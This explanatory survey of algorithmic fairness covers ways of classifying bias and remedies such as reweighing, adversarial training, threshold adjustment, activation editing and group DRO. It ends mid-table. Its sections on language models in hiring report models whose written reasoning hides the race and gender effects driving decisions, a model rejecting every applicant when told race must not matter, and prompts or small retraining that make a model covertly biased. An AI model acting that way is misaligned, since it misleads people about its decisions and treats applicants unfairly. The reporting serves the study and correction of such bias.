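Representation, aggregation and learning bias can all produce a gap in accuracy, but only representation bias is a shortage of data. The backwards feature was a case of aggregation bias, so balancing the data did not help. Representation bias can also occur without under-sampling. If 5% of the adults a hospital treats are pregnant, a representative sample will still contain few pregnant patients, and the model may perform poorly for them.

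Measurement bias is the hardest to assign to one of Du and colleagues' classes because it can produce signs of either. A label that understates a group's needs lowers the group's selection rate. An audit using a fairer label would also find that the model makes more errors for that group. Without such a label, the audit might find equal accuracy, because it would compare biased predictions with equally biased records.

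The two classes divide up model behaviour, so they miss unfairness that arises from how a model is evaluated or deployed. Narayanan cites a study of Kentucky, where introducing risk scores for defendants benefited white people more than Black people. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more in response to the scores than judges in racially mixed cities did. The scores were no more biased than the judges had been, and an auditor could have tested them thoroughly without finding the cause of the new disparity.

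Suresh and Guttag's seven sources give more guidance than the two classes about where to look for a problem. They are less useful for finding out whether a problem exists, because one system can have many of them and most have no measure of their own. Suresh and Guttag also decline to give a checklist of remedies, because they don't want to suggest that a general set of solutions exists.

### Classifying by causal mechanism

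Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, make the strongest argument against diagnosing a cause from a statistical pattern. They consider models that detect disease in medical images, and ask what even a perfect learner would pick up from a biased dataset. In an unbiased one, the features of an image that reveal a patient's group would add nothing to the features that the disease causes:

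P(label | disease features, group features) = P(label | disease features)

Three mechanisms break this equality. In a prevalence disparity, the disease is more common in one group. In a presentation disparity, the same disease looks different in different groups. In an annotation disparity, the people or programs that label the images apply different standards to different groups. Each mechanism may or may not be unfair.

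| Mechanism | Fair example | Unfair example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common a disease appears in each racial group |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease |
| Annotation | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis | A program that extracts labels from medical reports reads one language better than another |

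Jones and colleagues argue that the two examples in each row cannot be told apart from the data alone. A dataset can contain a strong link between age and disease whether ageing causes the disease or the clinic mostly saw healthy young people. Only knowledge of how the data came about can show which explanation is right. The right response depends on the explanation, since suppressing information about age might remove a distortion if the link comes from who the clinic saw, but would discard a real risk factor if ageing causes the disease.

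This undermines both of Du and colleagues' inferences, from group-related features to discrimination and from poor accuracy to a shortage of data. Jones and colleagues conclude that when presentation differs between groups, performance gaps alone are unlikely to be a meaningful measure of a model's bias.

Jones and colleagues also recommend different measures for different cases. If every difference between groups in the data is legitimate, they recommend equal opportunity, which compares predictions with the recorded labels. If some differences are unfair, they recommend measures such as demographic parity, because close agreement with unfair records is not desirable. Du and colleagues use both measures for the same class, although for Jones and colleagues the two rest on opposite assumptions about whether the data can be trusted.

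Jones and colleagues suggest that developers can tell a fair mechanism from an unfair one by imagining an unbiased setting in which the model might be used and asking whether the difference would still exist there. Differences in breast density would still exist, but differences in referral policy presumably would not. The test helps in clear cases, but it is partly circular because the developer must already have decided what an unbiased setting looks like. For example, if poorer patients arrive at hospital with more advanced disease, whether that difference would exist in an unbiased setting depends on whether one imagines a fairer hospital or a fairer society.

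The scheme is also limited to medical images, and each of its examples contains a single mechanism, whereas real datasets may contain several, some fair and some unfair. Jones and colleagues knew of no image analysis method that could handle fair and unfair mechanisms at once. Their scheme leaves out what happens when a model learns badly from good data, which is how a shortage of examples causes much of its harm.

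### The case for keeping two classes

The best defence of the simple division is a pair of cases that Suresh and Guttag themselves invent. A medical researcher builds a model to detect heart attacks and notices that it misses them more often in women than in men. She suspects that the training data include too few women with heart attacks, so she adds more, and the model improves. A colleague builds a model to judge job applications, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and notices that it rarely recommends women. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes, because the new ratings reflect the same prejudice as the old ones.

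The two classes would have helped in both cases. The heart-attack model makes more errors for women and needs more data, while the hiring model gives women worse outcomes, which more data of the same kind will not fix. Someone who had learned only that "biased data" cause unfairness would have no reason to expect more data to help one model and not the other. Suresh and Guttag need seven categories to describe everything that can go wrong, but the contrast that opens their paper is nearly the same as the one Du and colleagues draw.

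Auditors can also apply the division with little more than predictions, labels and a record of group membership. Identifying causal mechanisms requires a history of the dataset, and many of the harms that Shelby and colleagues list appear only after a system has been in use for some time. An auditor with the two classes in mind will also compare both outcomes and prediction quality across groups. Employment auditors who compare only selection rates may never learn that a test works for men and is close to random for women.

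But the heart-attack and hiring cases are such clear examples because the symptom happens to match the cause in each. The causes could be swapped while the selection rates and error rates stayed the same. If doctors had failed to diagnose many of the women in the hospital's records, the heart-attack model might miss women because its labels were wrong, and more records from the same doctors would not help. If the hiring model had been trained on very few applications from women, it might score qualified women too low, and adding more applications with fair ratings would raise their scores.

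Each of the two colleagues guessed at the cause, collected more data and checked whether the gap closed, and the results distinguished their cases. Du et al.'s classes can suggest which repair to try first, provided that the engineer measures again afterwards and accepts that the problem may belong to the other class or to neither.

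## Remedies for prediction outcome discrimination

Remedies for prediction outcome discrimination are all meant to weaken the link between a person's group and the model's prediction. Du and colleagues sort them by when an engineer applies them. An engineer can change the data before training, the quantity the model minimises during training, or the finished model or its outputs after training.

The definition of discrimination determines how much of the link between a protected attribute and the prediction a remedy should remove. *PopResume* (2026), a method for auditing software that scores résumés, splits the effect of a protected attribute on the score into a path through education and work experience, which it treats as lawful, and a path through name and address, which it treats as unlawful. Most remedies instead push towards equal selection rates or equal error rates, whatever causes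 the gap.

### Removing or replacing proxies

The simplest remedy is to delete features such as surname and ZIP code before training. This can reduce accuracy, because a ZIP code may provide useful information as well as a clue to race. In text, engineers can replace the feature instead, for example by changing first names such as Malik to "IDENTITY". They can also add a gender-swapped copy of every training text, so that male and female words appear equally often with each label. Du and colleagues warn that a network trained on balanced data may still encode gender or race.

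Deleting proxies also fails if the engineer misses one or needs the information it carries. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. Two of the colleges were historically Black (Howard and Morehouse) and two predominantly White (Georgetown and Emory). The language models they tested favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. To remove this proxy, an employer would have to delete where candidates studied.

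### Reweighing the examples

Reweighing keeps every feature and every example but changes how much each example counts in training. The weight depends on the person's group and label:

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the label) / share of people with both

The top line is the share expected if group and label were unrelated. In the earlier postcode example, the lender approved 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B.

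| | People | Expected share | Actual share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 60 | 25% | 30% | 0.83 |
| Group A, refused | 40 | 25% | 20% | 1.25 |
| Group B, approved | 40 | 25% | 20% | 1.25 |
| Group B, refused | 60 | 25% | 30% | 0.83 |

With these weights, approvals and refusals balance within each group and each postcode. In postcode 1, the 48 approvals and 32 refusals from group A now count as 40 approvals and 40 refusals, and the 8 approvals and 12 refusals from group B count as 10 of each. A model trained only on postcodes can therefore no longer use them to predict approval. That is the right result here, because the postcode indicated only group membership.

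Reweighing removes the association between group and label but not between group and features. Suppose income predicts repayment within each group and group A earns more. Income will still predict repayment after reweighing, so a model that uses income will still approve more people from group A.

### Penalising reliance on marked features

Another approach leaves the data alone and adds a penalty to the loss. Du and colleagues give this form:

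total loss = d₁(y, ŷ) + λ₁ × d₂(f_loc(x), r) + λ₂ × R(θ)

The first term is the ordinary prediction error, which compares the label y with the prediction ŷ. In the second term, f_loc(x) lists each feature's attribution score, and r is a list of human annotations. For the six-word sentence "The conversation with Malik was heartbreaking", r is [0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0], because only the name indicates race. The third term discourages the model from fitting quirks of the training data. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty.

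Du and colleagues call d₂ a distance, but a small distance between the attributions and the marks would mean that the model relied heavily on "Malik". To work as intended, d₂ must measure their overlap, for instance by adding up the squared attributions of the marked words. If "Malik" has an attribution of 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 × λ₁. If training reduces the attribution to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.01 × λ₁.

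The method depends on people marking the proxies. If nobody marks the street name as a proxy, the model can rely on it instead without penalty.

Other penalties act on the predictions, so nobody has to mark features. One, prejudice remover, penalises the association between the prediction and the protected attribute. A related method treats training as a game in which one player maximises accuracy and the other imposes a set amount of fairness. Both require a group label for each person in the training data.

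### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a form of fair representation learning, which tries to remove information about the protected attribute from a network's internal representation. An encoder, g, turns the features x into the representation, and a predictor, h, turns the representation into a prediction. A second network, the adversary h′, tries to recover the person's group from the same representation. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, write the usual objective in a form equivalent to this:

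choose g and h to minimise, and h′ to maximise: loss( h(g(x)), label ) − λ × loss( h′(g(x)), group )

Training alternates between updating the adversary to recover the group and updating the encoder so that the predictor does well and the adversary does badly. A larger λ gives more weight to making the adversary fail. Du and colleagues note that a large λ can also remove information the predictor needs, and that the training is hard to stabilise. Even when the adversary fails, a stronger classifier might still recover the group.

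If base rates differ, removing all information about the group from the representation makes some prediction errors unavoidable, because both groups must then have the same selection rate. Suppose the lender introduced at the start, with 60% good borrowers in group A and 20% in group B, approves 40% of each group. It must wrongly refuse at least 20% of group A and wrongly approve at least 20% of group B. Zhao and colleagues explain that when this happens, the two groups' error rates always add up to at least the difference in base rates, here 40 percentage points.

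Their alternative uses two adversaries, one for people with positive labels and one for people with negative labels. The encoder then has to hide group membership only among people with the same label. If it succeeds completely, the model satisfies equalized odds, and the gap in selection rates is no larger than the gap in base rates. Like any use of equalized odds, this version is suitable only where the labels are reliable.

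### Adjusting thresholds after training

An engineer can also leave the model as it is and use a different cut-off for each group when turning its scores into decisions. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2018) explains why this is an efficient way to equalise selection rates.

Suppose a lender normally approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Approving someone with a 48% chance is right 48% of the time, while refusing is right 52% of the time, so approval lowers the expected accuracy of that decision by 4 percentage points. For someone with a 30% chance, the loss is 40 points. To raise group B's selection rate with the least loss of accuracy, the lender should therefore start just below the cut-off and work down, which is the same as lowering group B's threshold. Likewise, raising group A's threshold lowers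 its selection rate with the least loss of accuracy.

Lipton and colleagues prove that no other rule achieves the same selection rates with higher accuracy. The proof assumes that the lender knows each applicant's true probability of repaying, but a real model only estimates it. Similar adjustments can aim at equalized odds. All these adjustments require the lender to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and Du and colleagues point out that this information is usually missing in practice.

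### How four methods compared

Du and colleagues tested four of these methods on the Adult census data, with gender as the protected attribute, and on COMPAS data about 6,167 defendants, with race as the protected attribute. They trained on half of each dataset, tested on 30%, and averaged the results over three runs. "Optimised pre-processing" edits both features and labels before training. "Calibrated odds" adjusts the trained model's predictions towards equalized odds. The selection ratio is the disadvantaged group's selection rate divided by the other group's. In the columns for true positive rates, a negative number means the disadvantaged group has the lower rate.

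| | Adult: accuracy | Adult: selection ratio | Adult: gap in true positive rates | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: selection ratio | COMPAS: gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | – | 0.386 | – | – | 0.747 | – |
| Untreated network | 0.836 | 0.347 | −0.094 | 0.658 | 0.741 | −0.160 |
| Reweighing | 0.832 | 0.654 | −0.106 | 0.652 | 0.788 | −0.186 |
| Optimised pre-processing | 0.778 | 0.573 | −0.107 | 0.665 | 0.959 | −0.018 |
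| Prejudice remover | 0.817 | 0.961 | 0.005 | 0.635 | 0.937 | 0.008 |
| Calibrated odds | 0.804 | 0.546 | 0.148 | 0.639 | 0.819 | 0.036 |

Prejudice remover did best on the Adult dataset. It nearly equalised selection rates and true positive rates, and reduced accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Reweighing reduced accuracy by just 0.4 points, but the ratio of selection rates was still 0.654, well below the usual threshold of 0.8. Reweighing also slightly widened the gap in true positive rates on both datasets.

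Optimised pre-processing was among the best methods on COMPAS and among the worst on Adult. Its accuracy of 0.778 on Adult is only slightly better than the 0.76 or so that a model would achieve by predicting a low income for everyone, because only about 24% of the people in that dataset have high incomes. On COMPAS the method appears to improve accuracy, but the difference amounts to about 13 people in a test set of 1,850, which could easily be chance.

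Calibrated odds is designed to equalise error rates, yet on the Adult dataset it turned a 9.4-point gap in true positive rates against women into a 14.8-point gap in their favour. Du and colleagues comment that a remedy can end up discriminating against the majority.

The accuracy figures cover everyone together, so they can't show whether prejudice remover's lost accuracy fell on men, on women or on both.

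### Repairing individual neurons

Retraining a large network is expensive, so some methods alter the trained network directly. The version in Du and colleagues' survey finds the neurons (the network's small computing units) that respond most to the protected attribute and sets their output to zero. FairFLRep, the method that Openja and colleagues published in 2025, changes the weights on connections between neurons instead:

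1. Run the network on labelled examples that it has not seen, and sort them by group and by label or by whether the network was right.
2. For each weight feeding the last layer, calculate how strongly it affects the output and how much it contributes to errors, with more emphasis on the disadvantaged group.
3. Select the weights that no other weight exceeds on both counts.
4. Search for new values of those weights that reduce a chosen measure of unfairness.

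The search starts with 100 candidate sets of values near the originals and moves them towards the best ones found so far, for up to 100 rounds. It ignores overall accuracy.

FairFLRep reduces unfairness but also lowers accuracy somewhat. Openja and colleagues ran each test 30 times and counted a win only when the difference was statistically significant and not negligible. On four tabular datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, FairFLRep was fairer than Arachne, a repair method designed to fix errors in general, in 26 comparisons and less fair in none, but it was less accurate in 10. It was fairer than LIMI, which retrains the network on extra generated examples, in 23 comparisons and less fair in none, but it was less accurate in 22.

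The benefit of choosing weights carefully is less clear. Openja and colleagues also combined Arachne's way of choosing weights with their own search. When gender was both the prediction target and the protected attribute, this hybrid tied with the full method on fairness in 23 of 32 comparisons. On tabular data, the full method won 18 comparisons against the hybrid and lost one.

### Editing language models used in hiring

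An employer that screens applicants with a language model could instruct it not to discriminate. Nguyen and Tan (2025) tried this with two small models in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. In a hiring task, the instruction raised the bias score of Google's Gemma 2B from 8.6 to 20.3 on a scale from 0 to 50. When they wrote that it was "very important" for race not to influence the decision, Gemma rejected every applicant.

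As an alternative, they looked for directions in the model's internal representation that carry race. Swapping two applicants' values along these directions changed the decision in the same way as swapping their names. They then replaced every applicant's values along those directions with the average. This reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%, but the edit could fail when they changed the prompt's format or stated the applicant's race outright.

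Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against bias worked in simple tests of larger models but not in more realistic tests. When they added a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for résumés where changing the name had changed the decision.

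Their remedy also edits the internal representation. They average the model's activations for texts about each group and take the direction, u, that leads from one average to the other, after some rescaling. The midpoint between the groups along this direction is b. For every activation vector v, the edit is

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

If the average along u is 5 for White-sounding names and 3 for Black-sounding names, then b is 4. Applicants at 5.3 and 2.9 both move to 4, and their components perpendicular to u don't change. Karvonen and Marks do this for race and gender in every layer.

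The remaining gaps were usually under 1% and always under 2.5%. The loss of general ability varied between models, with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falling by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The directions came from short artificial scenarios, yet the edit worked on real résumés and reduced the gap between colleges. It transferred much better than Nguyen and Tan's edit did, perhaps because the models were larger or the edit was different. Employers can use the edit only on models whose internals they can access, which rules out most commercial services.

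An edit also covers only the attributes someone thought to include, so correcting race and gender would leave a disability penalty in place. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations, stating each candidate's demographic details explicitly. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. Across ten pairs of models compared before and after this training, it enlarged all three effects.

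### Whether an edit removes the information

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) suggests that many edits to a model's representations hide information without removing it. The paper tests ways of switching the gender expressed by representations in the model Llama-2-7B. A newly trained classifier could recover the original gender from 78.1% of unedited representations and from 89% to 99% of those edited with older methods. The paper's own method reduced this to 63.3%, but it also lowered the accuracy of predicting the person's profession from the representation by 6.7 points.

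As with medical images, recovering gender from a representation does not show that the model uses it. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested more directly whether a model uses such information. They gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans, and approval rates did not differ by race. They then amplified the average difference between the two groups' activations and added it back. In some layers this reversed nearly all decisions, but only when they shifted the activations in one direction. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) similarly found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups, despite differences in an internal signal of expertise that can influence hiring.

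The mortgage result is weaker than it sounds, because Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied the difference by 5 to 40, which has a far larger effect than a name on an application. Their other experiments are more worrying for a lender. A second language model could write prompts that didn't ask for bias but still made Gemma biased against applicants with Black-sounding names, and retraining fewer than 6,000 of Gemma's parameters made it consistently biased. A model that passes a name-swap audit could therefore become biased after a later update or a change of prompt.

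### Whether a remedy may use the protected attribute

Reweighing, penalties and adversarial training can all use the protected attribute during training and withhold it from the finished model. Lipton and colleagues call such methods disparate learning processes. They are appealing because they seem to offer more equal outcomes along with equal treatment, since the finished model never receives anyone's group as an input.

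Lipton and colleagues argue that withholding people's group from a model often does not result in equal treatment. If the other features fully reveal a person's group, the model can infer it and apply any rule it could have applied with the group as an input. If they reveal it only partly, the model may treat people according to how typical of their group they look.

They illustrate this with invented hiring data in which employers hired purely on experience. Men had more experience, and women had longer hair. A model trained without any fairness constraint was 96% accurate and hired women at 26% of the men's rate. A group-blind method brought the rates almost level by favouring long hair, and accuracy fell to 74%. It rejected some women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and hired some less experienced men because theirs was long.

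Lipton and colleagues found a weaker version of the same effect in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme, after adding artificial bias against women to the records. The group-blind method changed 43 students in the test data from admitted to rejected, including five women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. It raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 71.4% to 77.6%. Separate thresholds raised the ratio to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% when accuracy was allowed to fall by less than one further point.

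Du and colleagues define prediction outcome discrimination by whether a model relies on information about group membership, yet the hair-length model passes a test of selection rates because it relies on such information more than before. The published figures do not rule out a similar explanation for prejudice remover's ratio of 0.961 on the Adult data.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) extends the criticism to incentives, arguing that a group-blind remedy that ignores the causes of a disparity may worsen the injustice it is meant to correct. If long hair raises applicants' scores in a model, for example, they have a reason to grow it.

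Separate thresholds are also open to the objection that they reject some people purely because of their group, even though those people have a better estimated chance of success than some accepted from the other group. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that this may itself count as discrimination in some settings. Their example undermines the idea that group-blind methods are neutral, but it does not show that selection rates should be equal. An employer could instead hire on experience and accept the gap in selection rates, which would be permissible under *PopResume*'s distinction between lawful and unlawful paths.

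American employment law largely rules out separate thresholds. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits intentional discrimination, or disparate treatment, and a 1991 amendment forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a screening model counts as such a test, separate thresholds are illegal in hiring, even though they are the most accurate remedy. Group-blind training is more likely to be legal. Lipton and colleagues consider it consistent with *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court decision that limits what employers can do about a test's racial results afterwards but lets them design a fairer test in advance. The federal retreat from the four-fifths rule reduces the pressure on employers to close gaps in selection rates, but it does not relax the ban on disparate treatment.

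In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation tightly restricts the processing of sensitive data that some remedies require, such as ethnic origin and health. Sex and age are not in this category. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. This exception can help a developer who needs group labels for reweighing or adversarial training. It does not authorise a lender to set a different threshold for each ethnic group, which would still have to comply with the EU's ban on direct discrimination.

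## Remedies for prediction quality disparity

Engineers who treat prediction quality disparity try to improve predictions for the group that the model serves badly. Equal error rates are not enough, because a model can also reach them by getting worse for the other groups. Du and colleagues' survey lists four methods: collecting more diverse data, generating synthetic data, transfer learning and multi-task learning. All four give the model more to learn from, which fits their view that under-representation is the usual cause. The survey's experiments tested none of them.

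### Matching the remedy to the source of error

The division of error into noise, bias and variance by Chen and colleagues helps an engineer choose.

| Main source of the group's extra error | Remedy | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Variance: too few examples for a flexible model | More examples from the group, or knowledge borrowed from related data | Train on different random samples and see whether predictions for the group change |
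| Bias: the type of model doesn't suit the group | A more flexible model, or a separate one for the group | Try a more flexible model on the same data and see whether the group's error falls |
| Noise: the features leave out something important | New measurements | See whether the group's error stays high after both other remedies |

The check for noise is the weakest because it works by elimination. The remedies can also conflict. Using a more flexible model to reduce bias may increase variance, because such a model usually needs more data.

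Giving a group's errors more weight is not in the table because it adds no information. If a model cannot fit both groups, weighting only changes which group it fits well. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about constraining a model to be fair. They recommend this only when there is reason to think the model's bias is already minimal, because the constraint increases the bias for one group.

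Chen and colleagues decide what else to measure by looking for clusters of people in which error rates differ most between groups. They sorted intensive-care patients by the topics in their clinical notes. Among cardiac patients, error rates ranged from 5% to 20% across ethnic groups, so a hospital might start by recording more about those patients. Because new measurements are expensive, Chen and colleagues suggest estimating a new feature's value before collecting it on a large scale.

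### Collecting more examples from the group

Du and colleagues cite *Faces of the World* as an example of targeted collection. The dataset is meant to contain equal numbers of face images for two genders and four ethnic groups. Whether targeting is worthwhile depends on the learning curves. Suppose a hospital has 3,600 labelled scans from group A and 400 from group B, matching their shares of its patients, and has the budget to label 1,000 more. For each group, the error is n^(−0.5) plus a floor of 5%, where n is the number of scans from that group.

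| | Error in A | Error in B | Average over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now (3,600 from A, 400 from B) | 6.67% | 10.00% | 7.00% |
| 1,000 more at random (4,500 from A, 500 from B) | 6.49% | 9.47% | 6.79% |
| 1,000 more from B (3,600 from A, 1,400 from B) | 6.67% | 7.67% | 6.77% |

Targeting cuts group B's error by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for a random draw. It also gives a slightly lower average error, which fits Rolf and colleagues' finding that small groups should supply more than their share of the data. Group A misses out on an improvement of less than 0.2 points.

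The hospital would have to estimate these curves first. Rolf and colleagues trained models on many subsets of their data, in which the ratio between the groups ranged from 1:8 to 1:1, and fitted curves to the results.

The example also assumes that training on scans from group A does not improve predictions for group B. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) analyses the opposite case, in which both groups share one fitted predictor and data from either can help both. If the features vary in the same way in both groups, having a limited sample adds the same expected error to each group's predictions, even when one group supplied far fewer examples. Collecting extra data specifically from the smaller group would then have little advantage.

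Targeted collection can be expensive. If group B makes up 10% of patients and nothing in the records identifies them, the hospital must contact about 10,000 people to find 1,000 members of the group. But group B still gains more from targeting than from a random draw as long as a targeted label costs less than ten times as much as an ordinary one. At ten times the cost, the budget would buy 100 labels from group B, the same number a random draw provides.

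Privacy is a harder problem. Wang, Wu and He (2022) warn in *FairIF* that collecting sensitive attributes on a large scale is expensive and risks leaks. Targeted collection also concentrates this risk on the minority. In the hospital example, a patient from group B would be 3.5 times as likely as one from group A to have a scan in the dataset. A developer can reduce the risk by generating data, using knowledge from other datasets or collecting group labels for only a small sample, but each method has weaknesses.

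### Synthetic data

A generator is a model that produces new examples resembling its training data. Du and colleagues describe a generator that created faces of all ages. They say that models trained on these faces predicted equally well even for people over 60.

An image generator trained on the same few images as the classifier may add little new information. If a hospital has 15 scans from a group, the generator may produce thousands of variations on those 15 with the same gaps. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) states that the generator must capture the target distribution faithfully for the method to succeed. This is hardest for the groups with the least data.

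*FairGen* (2026) rebalances rare combinations of group and disease while training an image generator, rewards variety within groups, and uses doctors' preferences to preserve signs of disease in rare cases. Classifiers trained on its images improved on a set of fairness measures by 95.9% for skin images, 80.0% for chest X-rays and 35.2% for brain scans. These percentages do not show that predictions improved for the worst-served group, because such measures also improve when predictions get worse for better-served groups.

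*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) presents a generator that composes images from separate demographic attributes, so it can produce combinations of age, sex and race that were missing from its training data. Classifiers trained only on CompDiff's synthetic chest X-rays had an average AUC of 0.796 on real X-rays, compared with 0.785 for classifiers trained on images from an earlier generator. On X-rays from another source, the AUCs were 0.736 and 0.728. The classifiers trained on CompDiff's images also missed disease less often in the comparisons by sex, race and age. These gains over the earlier generator are modest, and they don't show that synthetic images can replace real ones.

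*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) found that training on synthetic X-rays alone worked less well than training on a mix of synthetic and real ones. The best results came from training on synthetic X-rays first and then on real ones. With at least 30,000 real X-rays, this order worked better than training on both kinds together. It also improved fairness on several outside datasets, on every fairness measure used. Synthetic data therefore work better when they are added to real data than when they replace them, and the only convincing test is on real patients from the group.

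### Transfer and multi-task learning

Training on synthetic images and then on real ones is a form of transfer learning, in which a network trains on one dataset and then on another. The network has already learned useful features from the first dataset, so it needs fewer examples from the second, which reduces variance. In Du and colleagues' example, a network first trained on *Faces of the World* and then learned to detect facial attributes in a different dataset. Accuracy rose overall and for the race and gender subgroups.

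Multi-task learning trains one network on several tasks at once, such as classifying the gender, race and age of a face. The tasks share the network's middle layers, so labels for one task can improve the features available to the others. Du and colleagues report that this approach significantly improves accuracy for different demographic groups.

Borrowed knowledge can still leave large gaps. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, started from two speech models that had already learned from more than 400,000 hours of recordings, one of them in 1,406 languages. They then trained each model on five sets of six languages, with an hour of transcribed speech per language. The average character error rate never exceeded 30%, but for the worst-served language in each set it ranged from 24% to 115%. (The rate can exceed 100% because it includes characters that the system wrongly adds.)

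### Giving the group's errors more weight

If a training set has 900 examples from group A and 100 from group B, an engineer can make the groups count equally by multiplying the loss on each group B example by nine. The engineer can also oversample, drawing each group B example nine times as often as each group A example. Unlike the reweighing used against outcome discrimination, these methods are not designed to remove the association between group and label.

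Maheshwari and Perrot (2022), in *FairGrad*, adjust the weights throughout training. To pursue accuracy parity, their method keeps a number λ for each group, starting at zero, and updates it after every step:

λ ← λ + 0.01 × (overall error − group's error)

A group's weight in the total loss then works out as

weight = group's share of the data × (1 + sum of all λ) − λ

If the error is 10% in group A and 30% in group B, the overall error is 12%. One update gives λ = 0.0002 for group A and −0.0018 for group B, and raises group B's weight from 10% to 10.16%. The changes add up over thousands of steps.

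Maheshwari and Perrot allow negative weights and prove that exact fairness sometimes requires them. A negative weight rewards the model for mistakes about the better-served group, which is levelling down. They also warn that the method may become unreliable when groups are small. If a group has 50 members and a true error rate of 20%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 6 percentage points by chance, so the method may correct a gap that doesn't exist.

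### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average error in ordinary training with the error of whichever group is doing worst:

choose θ to minimise the largest of the groups' average losses

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced an efficient way to do this. Each group has a weight q, and the weights add up to 1. Training repeats these steps:

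1. Take some examples from a group and calculate their average loss, L.
2. Increase the group's weight: q ← q × exp(η × L), where η sets the speed of adjustment.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1.
4. Change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on those examples, by an amount proportional to q.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 50%, their losses are 0.2 and 0.8, and η is 1, which is much larger than in practice. After one update for each group, the weights are 35% and 65%. If the losses stay the same, they become 23% and 77% after the next round. The method requires data on people's groups during training but not afterwards.

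Sagawa and colleagues' early benchmarks showed that group DRO can fail to help when a large network fits its training examples almost perfectly, because every group's loss is then close to zero and weighting the groups has almost no effect. One task was to tell blond from dark hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. Ordinary training and group DRO both had an accuracy of 41.1% for the worst-served of four groups. When the researchers stopped training early, accuracy for the worst-served group was 88.3% with group DRO and 25.0% with ordinary training. Average accuracy was 91.8% with group DRO and 94.6% with ordinary training.

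Fixed weights were less dependable than group DRO in these experiments. When the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, accuracy for the worst-served group was 64.8% with more weight on small groups, 66.4% with ordinary training and 77.7% with group DRO.

Later results have been mixed. In a 2022 test on clinical algorithms, cited in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026), group DRO did not improve accuracy for the worst-served group.

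### Speech recognition in many languages

Bartelds and colleagues found that one reason group DRO can fail is that it gives more weight to groups with a high loss, even when the loss is high for reasons other than poor predictions. In their speech models, longer recordings tend to have higher losses. The Spanish recordings were long, so group DRO gave Spanish a large weight even though the models transcribed it better than most other languages. Noise has a similar effect, because a group whose loss cannot fall keeps gaining weight while the other groups lose it.

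Their own method, CTC-DRO, compares losses on batches of roughly equal total duration. It also changes the update to

q ← q × exp( η × L / (q + α) )

so that a group's weight grows more slowly the larger it already is. In the example with constant losses of 0.2 and 0.8, group DRO would eventually give the second group almost all the weight. With α = 0.1, its weight would settle at 86%.

Bartelds and colleagues compared the methods in 14 settings, ten with an hour of speech per language and four with more. The table shows the character error rate for the worst-served language in four of the 14 settings.

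| Starting model, data and worst-served language | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMS, one hour per language, Min Nan Chinese | 60.8% | 86.6% | 56.8% |
| XLS-R, one hour per language, Cantonese | 68.8% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| MMS, one hour per language, Japanese | 90.0% | 62.2% | 57.5% |
| XLS-R, more data, Cantonese | 97.2% | 102.9% | 51.4% |

Group DRO increased the worst-served language's error in seven of the 14 settings and the average error in all 14. CTC-DRO reduced the worst-served language's error in every setting, by up to 47.1% relative to ordinary training, and had the lowest average error in 13. Most languages did better, so this was not levelling down. But a system that gets half the characters in Cantonese wrong is still of little use to Cantonese speakers.

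### Heart scans with 15 Black subjects

*Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues, 2025) tested several remedies on networks trained with extremely few Black subjects. The networks learned to outline parts of the heart in MRI scans from 4,221 White subjects and 15 Black subjects. The scores measure how well a network's outlines overlap with those of human experts, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

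| Training method | Median score, White subjects | Median score, Black subjects |
|---|---|---|
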